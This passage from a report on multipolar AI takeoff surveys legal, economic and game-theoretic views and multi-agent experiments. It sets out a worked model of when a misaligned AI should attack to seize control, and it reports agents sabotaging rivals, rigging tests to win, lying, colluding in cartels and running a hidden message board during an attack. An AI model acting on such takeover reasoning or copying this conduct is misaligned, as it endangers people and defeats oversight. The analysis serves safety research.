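### Would the law protect people?

The model also requires people to have something that AIs want to buy. Salib and Goldstein think this could remain true even if AIs become better than people at every job. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that wants to use every available computer chip to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers.

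This works only if people don't consume the resource the AI is shortest of. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. They also accept that economic rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had no use for human labor.

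Hanson's retirees live off their property, so they don't need to work. But AIs could protect property among themselves without protecting what humans own. The fear that one robbery will lead to another depends on nobody knowing where the robberies would stop. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that an obvious boundary between humans and AIs would weaken that fear, because AIs could treat robbing humans as a special case. Each AI would also expect the others to be on its side of the boundary, which would make a plot easier to organise. The post therefore suggests that people would be safer among a wide variety of AIs and human-machine combinations under the same laws.

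Hanson reached a similar conclusion in a 1994 essay on uploads, meaning software copies of human minds. He observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and he advised against treating uploads as property or banishing them to space. The law now treats every AI as property, which sets a very clear boundary between AIs and people. Salib and Goldstein would remove part of that boundary by giving AIs the same contract law as people. But they would deny AIs the rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely and keep secrets, because any of these could upset the balance of power. Those limits may well be necessary, but they would keep AIs in a separate legal class.

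An AI might also obey the law only until it was strong enough to break it safely. Economic rights could help it gain that strength, because it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it for seeking dangerous power. They also propose investing in defences, such as a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. A later section discusses whether a bargain can last while one side is rapidly growing stronger.

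### Can institutions keep up?

An AI can stop trading with a cheat within seconds, but a lawsuit usually takes months. If a case were filed at the start of a one-month takeoff and took six months to decide, the court would rule five months after the takeoff ended. Legislatures are slow too. Salib and Goldstein call legal change "slow and laborious," so they want AI rights in place before they are needed. They also worry about whether people can retrain fast enough, because new kinds of work might remain worth paying humans for only a few years instead of decades.

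The legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued that close-knit neighbours settle most disputes through informal norms and concern for their reputations, with very little formal law. Salib and Goldstein discuss his argument but think informal norms work much less well in a large economy of strangers, which they expect AIs to form. But AIs might keep better records of one another's conduct than neighbours do, and experiments described later in this report show current AI agents forming norms.

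If AIs need rules that work at machine speed, they will probably have to write and enforce most of those rules themselves. People could set general principles in advance and hear appeals afterwards, but they couldn't judge each case as it arose. Hanson hopes humans and AIs will live under one law, but the faster AIs develop, the harder it will be for people to help run it.

### Is a slow takeoff safer?

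If human institutions are slow, a longer takeoff should help them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, favor a longer takeoff partly because safety researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. They also argue that concern would spread as the danger became more obvious, and that total safety work might grow hundreds of times.

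Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expect a slow takeoff to produce a more multipolar world, because developers would license their systems widely and competitors would have time to catch up. This would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now, and failure or betrayal by a single AI would do less damage, but they aren't sure that it is good overall. They recommend steering towards a slow takeoff while aiming most safety research at a fast one, which would leave less time to do the work later.

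*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs a related argument by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. If progress is continuous, researchers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and regulators can respond to systems that already exist. An extra month during takeoff is therefore worth more than an extra month before it. On this argument, developing AI sooner could also make takeoff slower. If developers wait while computing power accumulates, they may put all of it to use at once and cause a sudden jump. Starting earlier would use up the surplus gradually, while there are still few leading companies and coordination is easier.

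A reader replied that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology, but companies can choose whether to accelerate. The reader guessed that acceleration might raise the odds of survival from 5% to 50% if surplus computing power matters a great deal and making AI safe is only moderately difficult. The reader also guessed that it might lower the odds from 1% to zero if the technology allows a fast takeoff and safety is very hard. Whether moving quickly is good advice therefore depends on facts about the technology that are still in dispute. The case for preferring a slow takeoff, if one is possible, doesn't depend on those facts.

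A slow takeoff looks safer on the whole. Engineers who make small changes are more likely to catch a fault before it becomes a disaster, and outsiders have time to notice a reckless project and stop it. But small steps can add up to a large risk. Twenty steps that each carry an independent 2% chance of catastrophe carry a combined chance of about 33%. Each step may also get less scrutiny than a single dramatic leap would. Scientists checked whether the first nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere before they ran it, but a slow takeoff might never have such an obvious moment to stop and check.

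Years of safe experience could also make people complacent. People rarely check a calculator's arithmetic, and they may come to trust AI in the same way, even as newer systems behave differently from the ones they learned to trust. Meanwhile, they would be building more of the economy around AI. By the time they saw a good reason to stop, they might depend on it for electricity, food deliveries and medical care, and few governments would be willing to shut it down.

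## The view that gradual growth among many AIs leads to conflict

A slow takeoff gives people time to catch mistakes, but it could also leave many capable AIs with different goals running side by side for years. Hanson expects AIs in that position to become trading partners. Other writers expect some of them to attack, because an AI that is about to fall behind may never get a better chance. Some writers also argue that people could lose control of the future even if no AI attacked anyone.

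### Attacking before it is too late

In many stories of slow takeover, an AI behaves well for years while it gathers money and knowledge, then strikes when it is sure to win. The pseudonymous blogger titotal objects that the AI might not have years. If every AI wants all the resources it can get for its own goal, each new AI threatens the older ones as well as people. Developers also upgrade their software all the time, and even an upgrade is a threat, because an AI that wants a universe full of blue paperclips gets nothing from a successor that prefers red ones.

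*A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes a hypothetical model with its own goals that has just finished training and is being tested before release. The model expects its developers to train it further, which may change those goals, and it expects a competitor to finish another model soon, if one hasn't already. The post concludes that such a model would probably do best to attempt a takeover even with very poor odds.

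A small model shows the tradeoff. Suppose an AI that attacked now would succeed with chance *s*, and each month of waiting adds *g* to that chance. Each month also brings a chance *h* that its developers replace it or a rival overtakes it, after which it can achieve nothing. If it waits a month and then attacks, its overall chance of success is (1 − *h*)(*s* + *g*), so it should wait only when

(1 − *h*)(*s* + *g*) > *s*.

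Suppose an AI's attack has a 10% chance of success now (*s* = 0.10) and would have a 12% chance in a month (*g* = 0.02). If the monthly risk of replacement is 5%, waiting a month gives the AI a 0.95 × 0.12 = 11.4% chance of success, which is better than 10%, so it waits. If the risk is 25%, waiting lowers the chance to 0.75 × 0.12 = 9%, so the AI attacks at once, although it has a 90% chance of failing.

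Even the patient AI would attack while it was still more likely to lose than to win. Rearranging the inequality shows that it should attack once *s* reaches *g*(1 − *h*)/*h*. With a 5% monthly risk, that threshold is a 0.38 chance of winning, which the AI reaches after 14 months if nothing has replaced it by then.

Faster AI progress raises both *g* and *h*, so it can favor either attacking now or waiting. Suppose faster progress raises the monthly risk from 5% to 25%. If the AI's monthly gain rises only from 0.02 to 0.03, waiting gives 0.0975 and the AI attacks now. If the gain rises to 0.06, waiting gives 0.12 and the AI waits. The choice depends on how fast the AI improves compared with how fast replacements arrive. titotal concludes that the AIs worst at improving themselves have the most reason to attack immediately, because their odds will only get worse.

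The model assumes that an AI gets nothing once something replaces it. If its successors shared some of its goals, it would have more reason to wait, as Hubinger argued in his debate with Shah. Suppose a failed attack would alarm people enough to stop those successors from ever taking over. In the case with a 25% risk, the AI should then wait if it expects replacement to be worth more than 4% of a successful takeover. *A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* treats such waiting as bad news, because it would mean fewer early attacks and less warning.

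titotal finds the prospect of early attacks fairly reassuring, because most would fail and put people on their guard. In one of his simulations, a thousand AIs each estimate how long they need to prepare. The right answer is ten years, and their guesses average ten with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident AI attacks first, typically after about four years. With only ten AIs, the first attack usually comes after about seven and a half years, which is still too early. With three, there is a decent chance that the first attacker is ready.

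The simulation treats the guesses as independent, but a thousand copies of one model might all make nearly the same guess, so the number of different models matters more than the number of AIs. People might also learn the wrong lesson from a clumsy attack and decide that rogue AIs are easy to beat. titotal accepts this but doubts that people would stay complacent through a series of increasingly serious attacks. He says his argument fails if an AI can go from harmless to unstoppable too quickly for people to respond.

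### When the first to attack wins

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, AI safety researcher Seth Herd argues that people could start a war between AIs even if every AI faithfully followed orders. Whoever controls the first very capable AI could use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building one. But in a slow takeoff, that AI would have to rely on fairly conventional methods, such as sabotaging rival projects and then watching for new ones. This could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the AI's owners might not dare to try. More and more people would then control AIs that can improve themselves.

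Any of these owners could order an AI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, and use them to become more intelligent and develop new weapons. It could do this underground, or far from Earth if necessary. Herd thinks the first to do so would probably win. He describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, played only once, with no chance for the losers to retaliate. Owners who wanted peace would have to worry that someone more ruthless would move first.

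The danger grows with the number of owners. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, independently of the others. Five owners would have about a 61% chance of getting through ten years without an attack, while a hundred owners would have about a one in 23,000 chance. Herd thinks a handful of governments could survive this situation for a while, as the nine nuclear powers have so far, but not indefinitely.

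All of this assumes that attackers have the advantage. If defences improve as fast as weapons, or if owners can't hide their preparations, attacking first may gain little. A later section compares the time needed for attack and defence.

A reader also noticed a tension in Herd's argument. If the first attack wins, the first owner should be able to carry out a pivotal act, since that is also an attack. But the first AI might be too weak to stop its rivals, and by the time AIs had grown strong enough, many owners might have one. In a fast takeoff, the first AI could become strong enough before it had rivals. Herd later changed his mind and now expects the first owners to attempt a pivotal act before powerful AI spreads, even if the act is risky. He hopes they will declare a worldwide halt to further development and share the benefits.

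Rivals might also unite against an attacker. titotal points out that if one AI came close to defeating everyone else, all the others would have a reason to help people stop it. This resembles the mutual protection that could sustain law among AIs, but this defense works only if the others see the attack coming.

The same distrust could break up an alliance of AIs against people. titotal gives two allied AIs 50 points each if they both keep waiting and growing. An AI that attacks its waiting partner gets 51 and leaves the partner with 10, and if both attack, they get 20 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma only because a surprise attack earns one point more than mutual waiting. If it earned 49, the game would be a stag hunt, and two AIs that trusted each other could keep waiting. So whether such an alliance would last depends on how much an AI would gain from a surprise attack, which nobody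 knows.

*The Polarity Problem* argues that people would be safer with many superintelligent AIs than with one. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it wants what people want, then people with a single AI have a 10% chance of having it on their side, while in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would be on their side. This depends on the AIs differing from one another, because copies of one model would probably be all aligned or all misaligned, and so no safer than a single AI. Allies with a tenth of the power would also be of limited use in Herd's scenario, where whoever attacks first can defeat everyone else.

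*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* cites nature, where powerful agents with different goals usually end up helping, avoiding or ignoring one another. But biologists today can observe only the relationships that lasted, so species that rivals wiped out are missing from the sample. Also, few animals have ever been able to destroy all their competitors at once.

### Why capable agents might still fight

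War destroys things that both sides want, so two intelligent AIs should normally be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine when AIs would fail to reach one. Their work comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Conflict could cause such suffering because an AI that wants to extort another has a reason to threaten it with whatever it most wants to avoid. If the victim cares about people or animals, the extorting AI might threaten to make enormous numbers of them suffer, and it might carry out the threat.

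Conflict can start when one side doesn't know how strong the other is or how willing it is to fight. A country might attack because it thinks its opponent will probably give up quickly, then end up in a long war. Sharing information could prevent this, but it could also expose a weakness or a secret weapon. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that AIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the two sides need to reach a settlement.

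AIs may also fight because they can't make binding promises, particularly when one is quickly becoming stronger (discussed in a later section). Better ways of making promises would help with this, but not with incompatible demands, such as when two AIs each commit to holding out for 55% of the world's resources. Such demands can arise because each side may have to commit before it knows what the other has committed to. More credible commitments could also make conflict worse by encouraging AIs to issue threats.

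Clifton thinks the early part of a slow takeoff with many AIs could be especially dangerous. AIs might become able to start destructive wars well before they can examine each other's workings or design trustworthy successors. During that time, they might be little better than people at avoiding war. An AI that could make itself easier to inspect might put off doing so, because a rival could pull ahead while it did the work. Later AIs might solve these problems, although some minds may always be too complex to check. The length of this risky period could therefore matter more than the length of the whole takeoff. A faster takeoff might shorten the period, but would also leave people less time to prepare.

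Training could make AIs more inclined to fight. If developers reward an AI for finishing ahead of its opponent, training encourages it to harm the opponent even when it also loses points. For example, losing 1 point while the opponent loses 3 increases its lead by 2. Evolutionary theorists have found that selection can favor spite in much the same way. An AI that values its rival's losses will accept fewer peaceful settlements, because those losses partly make up for its own in a war. Clifton suggests finding the kinds of training that produce such preferences and removing them where this doesn't make the AI less competitive.

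Clifton also discusses surrogate goals, which would make threats less harmful. Developers would design an AI to respond to a threat of something harmless, such as running simulations of clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against what its owner values. An extortionist could then use the harmless threat and get the same response. If bargaining still failed and the extortionist carried out the threat, it would waste some computing power instead of causing suffering.

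### Competition without a war

Critch describes a future in which AIs cooperate well with one another and people still lose everything. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that don't automate fall behind. The most automated firms trade increasingly with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else. Banks run by people are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, leaving regulators few records to examine. Because goods are so cheap, it is hard to show a court that consumers were harmed. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms too heavily to stop them.

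Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms, and stricter countries must relax theirs or fall behind. Every version ends with the firms using up resources that people need to survive. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that carries on regardless of which agents perform each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Because fixing or shutting down one firm might change very little, Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

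He thinks this can happen at any takeoff speed, but speed matters more in his stories about war. In one, two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons and set it to retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Having officials give the final order doesn't help if the system gives them false information. A slower war would allow more time to make peace, although a long war with increasingly lethal robots could also eventually kill everyone.

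Christiano doubted that competition alone would lead to the production web. If each firm's AI were aligned with its shareholders, it would pay them their profits and work hard to secure food and oxygen for them when these ran short. An AI that kept its board happy while drifting from what the board really wanted would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and developers should solve that problem directly. Critch replied that boards would loosen control themselves. Regular meetings with the AI would slow a firm down, so each board would tell its AI to check in less often, even though all the boards would prefer every firm to slow down.

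They also disagreed about how much firms would lose by looking after people. Christiano considered an investor who saves 95% of its income while everyone else saves 99%. He estimated that the investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is closer to a third. Either way, a firm could spend a good deal on people without rivals driving it out of business. Critch thought a culture that cared only about efficiency might gain a different advantage by automating sooner. It might then threaten its neighbours, who would feel forced to copy it. These steps would add up, even though each could be too small to make governments act.

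The researcher Carl Shulman thought governments would act. A few great powers control most of the world economy, and they regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that the race was about to kill them, and they would be few enough to strike a deal. Critch still put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures racing each other to extinction this century, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power. Shulman accepted that his argument would weaken if AI allowed small firms and countries to match the great powers, the situation Herd warns of.

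### Gradual disempowerment

Governments are a weaker safeguard if they too stop needing people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. About 60% of American output goes to workers, who spend much of it on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If AI did all this work, people might keep their votes but lose much of the influence that makes governments listen. Some oil-rich states already show that governments can become less responsive to their citizens when they don't depend on taxes.

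This can happen without any AI seeking power. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on people for its defence may fall behind its rivals. Attempts to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. If the state taxes AI profits and shares out the money, people can still buy what they need, but they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

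Competition could also favor AIs that care less about people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a population of AIs that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned AI leaves people a share *x* of its resources, and a misaligned AI leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources. Misaligned AIs spread whenever *σq* is less than *x*.

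Suppose aligned AIs leave people 10% and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones. If monitors take 15% of what an offender has, the average penalty is 7.5%, which is less than 10%, so misaligned AIs spread. If they take 30%, the average penalty is 15%, which is enough to stop the spread. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, some of them will be misaligned too, and detection will get worse as misalignment spreads. With the 30% penalty, misaligned AIs then die out if they make up less than a third of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population. The result holds only if AIs that keep more resources spread faster. Developers could weaken that link by deciding which models to copy, which Mohseni counts as a form of sanction.

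Mohseni also doubts that competition among AIs for human help would protect people for long. Competition can raise people's share only up to the value of what they contribute. If human help accounts for a fifth of what AIs produce, AIs that don't care about people will give them at most a fifth of the resources, and nothing once they no longer need the help. Laws could still protect people, but only if something enforced them. If the enforcer is another AI, people's safety depends on what that AI cares about.

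In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that stories of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that could stop it. People who saw their influence shrinking would organise, and governments might change course. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to cause major social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and they think AI could help governments predict and suppress protests.

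*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Strikes and refusals to serve are powerful while firms and armies need people, but lose most of their force when that need ends. A slow takeoff would give people more years to use these forms of resistance, but each year's losses might seem too small to fight over.

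## The view that cooperation is a separate skill and has to be built

The three views described so far predict how AIs will treat one another from their intelligence, their goals and the balance of power between them. Researchers in cooperative AI argue that these factors are not enough, because very capable agents can work badly together even if each does exactly what its principal wants. If they are right, someone has to build the ability to cooperate and the institutions that support it, and takeoff speed determines how much time there is to do so.

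Dafoe and colleagues divide this ability into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrate each with self-driving cars, which could steer and brake perfectly without any of them. A self-driving car needs to understand whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. It needs to communicate quickly when it sees debris that could endanger the cars behind. Commitment matters when a driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the road. The driver would let other cars past, but only if none of them would take the space. All the drivers in a city might be better off with an institution such as a well-designed congestion charge.

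Alignment researchers try to make an AI want what its principal wants. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem, and they call the problem of reconciling several principals "horizontal". Solving the vertical problem doesn't solve the horizontal one, because loyal agents take on their principals' conflicts. Hammond and colleagues go further, arguing that capable, aligned agents can produce disastrous results together even if their goals are very similar.

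One reason for this view is that good conduct can put an agent at a disadvantage. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten keep fishing and come home with a full catch. Next time, more captains may ignore the warning. Making a few more captains conscientious won't help much if ignoring the warning still brings in more fish.

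A group can also do harm that none of its members could do alone. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to get AI models to write insecure code. Single models succeeded less than 3% of the time. The success rate rose to 43% when the researchers split the work between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few safeguards. A developer that tested each model separately would have missed this risk.

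Dafoe and colleagues want cooperation research to start early because cooperation depends on established vocabularies, precedents and protocols. Once many agents rely on a bad convention, it can be hard to replace, just as two hunters in a stag hunt can get stuck hunting hares. A slow takeoff would therefore give researchers more time, but it would also give agents more time to settle into bad conventions. In a fast takeoff, the first very powerful AIs might have only the cooperative abilities they happened to pick up in training.

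AI could speed up this work too. Hammond and colleagues suggest that it could search for compromises, monitor agreements and mediate disputes. But they warn that AIs able to solve human cooperation problems might create more complex ones among themselves, much as adults can stop children from fighting but still fight each other.

### Building a game together

If greater capability reliably led to cooperation, there would be less need to study cooperation separately. Experiments with current agents offer some evidence on whether it does. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with its Claude models. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum, built their own tools and began to specialise. A group running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents working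 separately on assigned parts of the code found 21.

But the group used about four times as much computation, and around half of its discoveries were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient. This was also an easy kind of teamwork, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work.

Anthropic then tried a task in which the agents depended on one another. It asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm had a forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours to work. Anthropic counted how many of the agents' proposed code changes each swarm merged into the main version.

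Anthropic also measured how much the agents worked on each other's files. An agent's code-sharing score is the average proportion of its files that other agents wrote, giving more weight to files in which it wrote a larger share. For example, an agent that wrote all of one file and half of another would score about 17%. The models differed as follows:

| Claude models | Proposals merged | Code sharing |
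|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large swarms | Agents changed the same files, but their changes often clashed |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Agents kept largely to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In the 80-agent swarms, Sonnet 4.6 agents made 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 agents made 980, but most went unresolved. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this problem mainly because they hardly worked together. Someone who looked only at the merged work would have thought these agents had learned to cooperate. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files, and even its code sharing was fairly low in absolute terms.

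Dividing up the work can be sensible, and human programmers do it too. But agents that can avoid clashes only by working separately will struggle with jobs that are hard to divide. Greater capability didn't remove this limitation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 ranks Mythos Preview as the more capable model, yet agents running either model kept to their own parts of the work.

Telling the agents which roles to fill, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players. Anthropic blames this partly on the models' poor taste, so the quality of the games is weak evidence of how well the agents coordinated.

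### Agents with conflicting instructions

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to a Python program and told each to move it to a different language. None of the copies initially knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

Agents running every model soon treated the others' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They undid changes, disguised their own activity and tried to shut each other out of the system. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

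- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a settlement.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going when time ran out.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in about 118 of 120 runs (98%). Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Agents could also reach peace passively, when they refused to escalate further and so stopped competing. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours, while the two older models left dozens of runs unresolved.

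In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage, explained their conflicting instructions and asked for a human to step in. But the 98% figure doesn't reflect what happened before the truce. In some runs, a Mythos agent first won by force and then gave up its advantage, so peace depended on the winner's restraint. Anthropic concluded that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly.

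Mythos 5 agents sometimes settled the matter with a contest to see which language ran the program fastest. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor Rust. It won, and the others handed over the program. The contest ended the conflict effectively, but the losing agents had abandoned their users' instructions under a deal the agents had made themselves. A truce between agents can therefore be a poor result for some of their users.

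Hubinger expects similar AIs to cooperate easily. The agents in this experiment were copies of one model, but they fought when given different instructions, as Shah's objection would suggest. Mythos 5's truces fit Hubinger's expectation better. Anthropic based the task on behavior it had seen in real use but designed the instructions to conflict, so we can't tell from the results how often agents would fight in ordinary work.

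### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation in a game where ten copies of a model had 20 rounds to complete tasks that each required four pieces of information. Other agents held most of the pieces, and a public directory showed who had what. Sharing a piece was free and the sender kept a copy, so agents had nothing to lose by helping each other. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

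The best strategy is simple: ask for every missing piece, answer every request truthfully and submit each task once it is complete. A program that did this finished 204 tasks on average. To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues also ran versions in which software made all the requests or answered them all. With requests automated, the models had to choose whether to share. With replies automated, they only had to ask for the right pieces and submit the finished tasks. Scores for six of the eight models, as a percentage of the program's, were:

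| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 scored far below the company's less capable o3-mini. It reached 95% when software answered for the other agents, so it could do the work, but it did badly when it had to share information. Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding or bargaining in 39% of the private notes that o3 wrote before acting. In one, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. They found no such talk in the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1-mini, by contrast, often failed even when the other agents gave it everything it asked for.

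Withholding may not explain all the low scores. In the normal game, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests, but its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. Unwillingness to share seems unlikely to have caused such a drop. The larger number of requests may have confused the model.

Across all eight models, Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between performance in the game and general capability, which they measured by how highly people rated each model's answers. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship is still possible. The comparison shows that a more capable model can cooperate less well, but not that capability makes no difference in general.

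Small changes to the game helped substantially. When Yadav and colleagues added a $1,000 bonus for each piece shared to the $10,000 earned for each completed task, o3 went from completing 34 tasks to about 100. Spelling out the best strategy roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped several models but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%, perhaps because it had used that information to coordinate. Different models needed different changes, and even with them most remained well below the program's score.

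### Reasoning and selfishness

Helping had a cost in an experiment by Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. They had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute to a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. In a pool of *N* agents, an agent that contributed *c* tokens therefore received

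20 − *c* + 1.6 × (total contributions)/*N*.

With all seven agents in one pool, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. Each agent therefore does best by contributing nothing, but if they all do this, each gets 20 tokens instead of the 32 they could have had. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. They couldn't send messages, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't build individual reputations.

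Conventional language models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed 5.4 to 12.6. People in an earlier version of the experiment had contributed 18.3. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that improving a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make it more cooperative.

When o3-mini was tested at three levels of reasoning effort, though, it contributed more as the effort increased, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. These results therefore don't show that reasoning itself makes models selfish. The difference between reasoning models and conventional ones may come from other parts of their training.

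Greater contributions didn't make o3-mini better off either. The game gave agents another 20 tokens per round for rewards and punishments, so members of a group that contributed nothing and punished nobody would each have received 40 tokens. At the highest reasoning effort, o3-mini averaged 37. Punishment is a likely cause, since each token spent on it took three from the target.

Agents in this game had no instructions to help the group, so a low contribution could be a competent choice by a selfish agent. The free-sharing game is stronger evidence that cooperation is a separate ability, because agents had instructions to cooperate and gained nothing by being selfish. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish how more recent models behave.

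### What training changes

Training can change how a model treats other agents without making it less intelligent. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude models lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. It left out this training for Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behavior disappeared.

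That claim is slightly too strong, because Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that the model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models. It did none of the other things. Opus 4.8 also ran its business less well than Opus 4.7, though its better behaviour may not be the reason. Andon Labs suspects that long chains of reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its notes more often and lost useful details. It did better with less reasoning, but still not as well as Opus 4.7.

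Removing the training may have had another drawback. Anthropic reports in its system card that Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier than Opus 4.7 to manipulate with malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. An agent that is less suspicious of others may compete more fairly but also be easier to exploit.

The improvement did not carry over to every later model. Less than two weeks after the release of Opus 4.8, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. That August, Vending Times (2026) reported a test in which Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with rivals, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one. Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

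Many of these agreements may have been bad for customers, who benefit when a cartel breaks up. The number of agreements a model breaks therefore indicates how reliable it is as a partner, not how much harm it does. (A later section discusses price-fixing between AI agents.) TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* also cautions that a model's behavior in a simulation doesn't prove it would do the same in a real business.

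Training agents to work as a team carries risks too. Anderson describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents set up a hidden message board and shared methods, and at least one decided to continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction was an important reason they deferred to the group. The company had deliberately turned off its monitoring for these tests and reduced the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, so the incident is weaker evidence of how agents behave in normal use.

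Anderson sees a difficult tradeoff. An agent that sticks to its assigned task is less likely to join a group that has gone wrong, but it may fight anyone who gets in its way, as the agents with conflicting instructions did. An agent that gives way easily will avoid such fights but may join in collusion. Researchers therefore can't simply train agents to cooperate as much as possible. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that agents can use cooperative skills to exclude or coerce others.

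### Will better models close the gap?

Someone who expects cooperation to improve with capability could point out that newer models did much better in Anthropic's experiments. Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files without constant clashes, and Mythos 5 agents nearly always made peace. Hammond and colleagues themselves expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI improves. On this view, the failures seen in older models will mostly disappear before AI is powerful enough to make them catastrophic.

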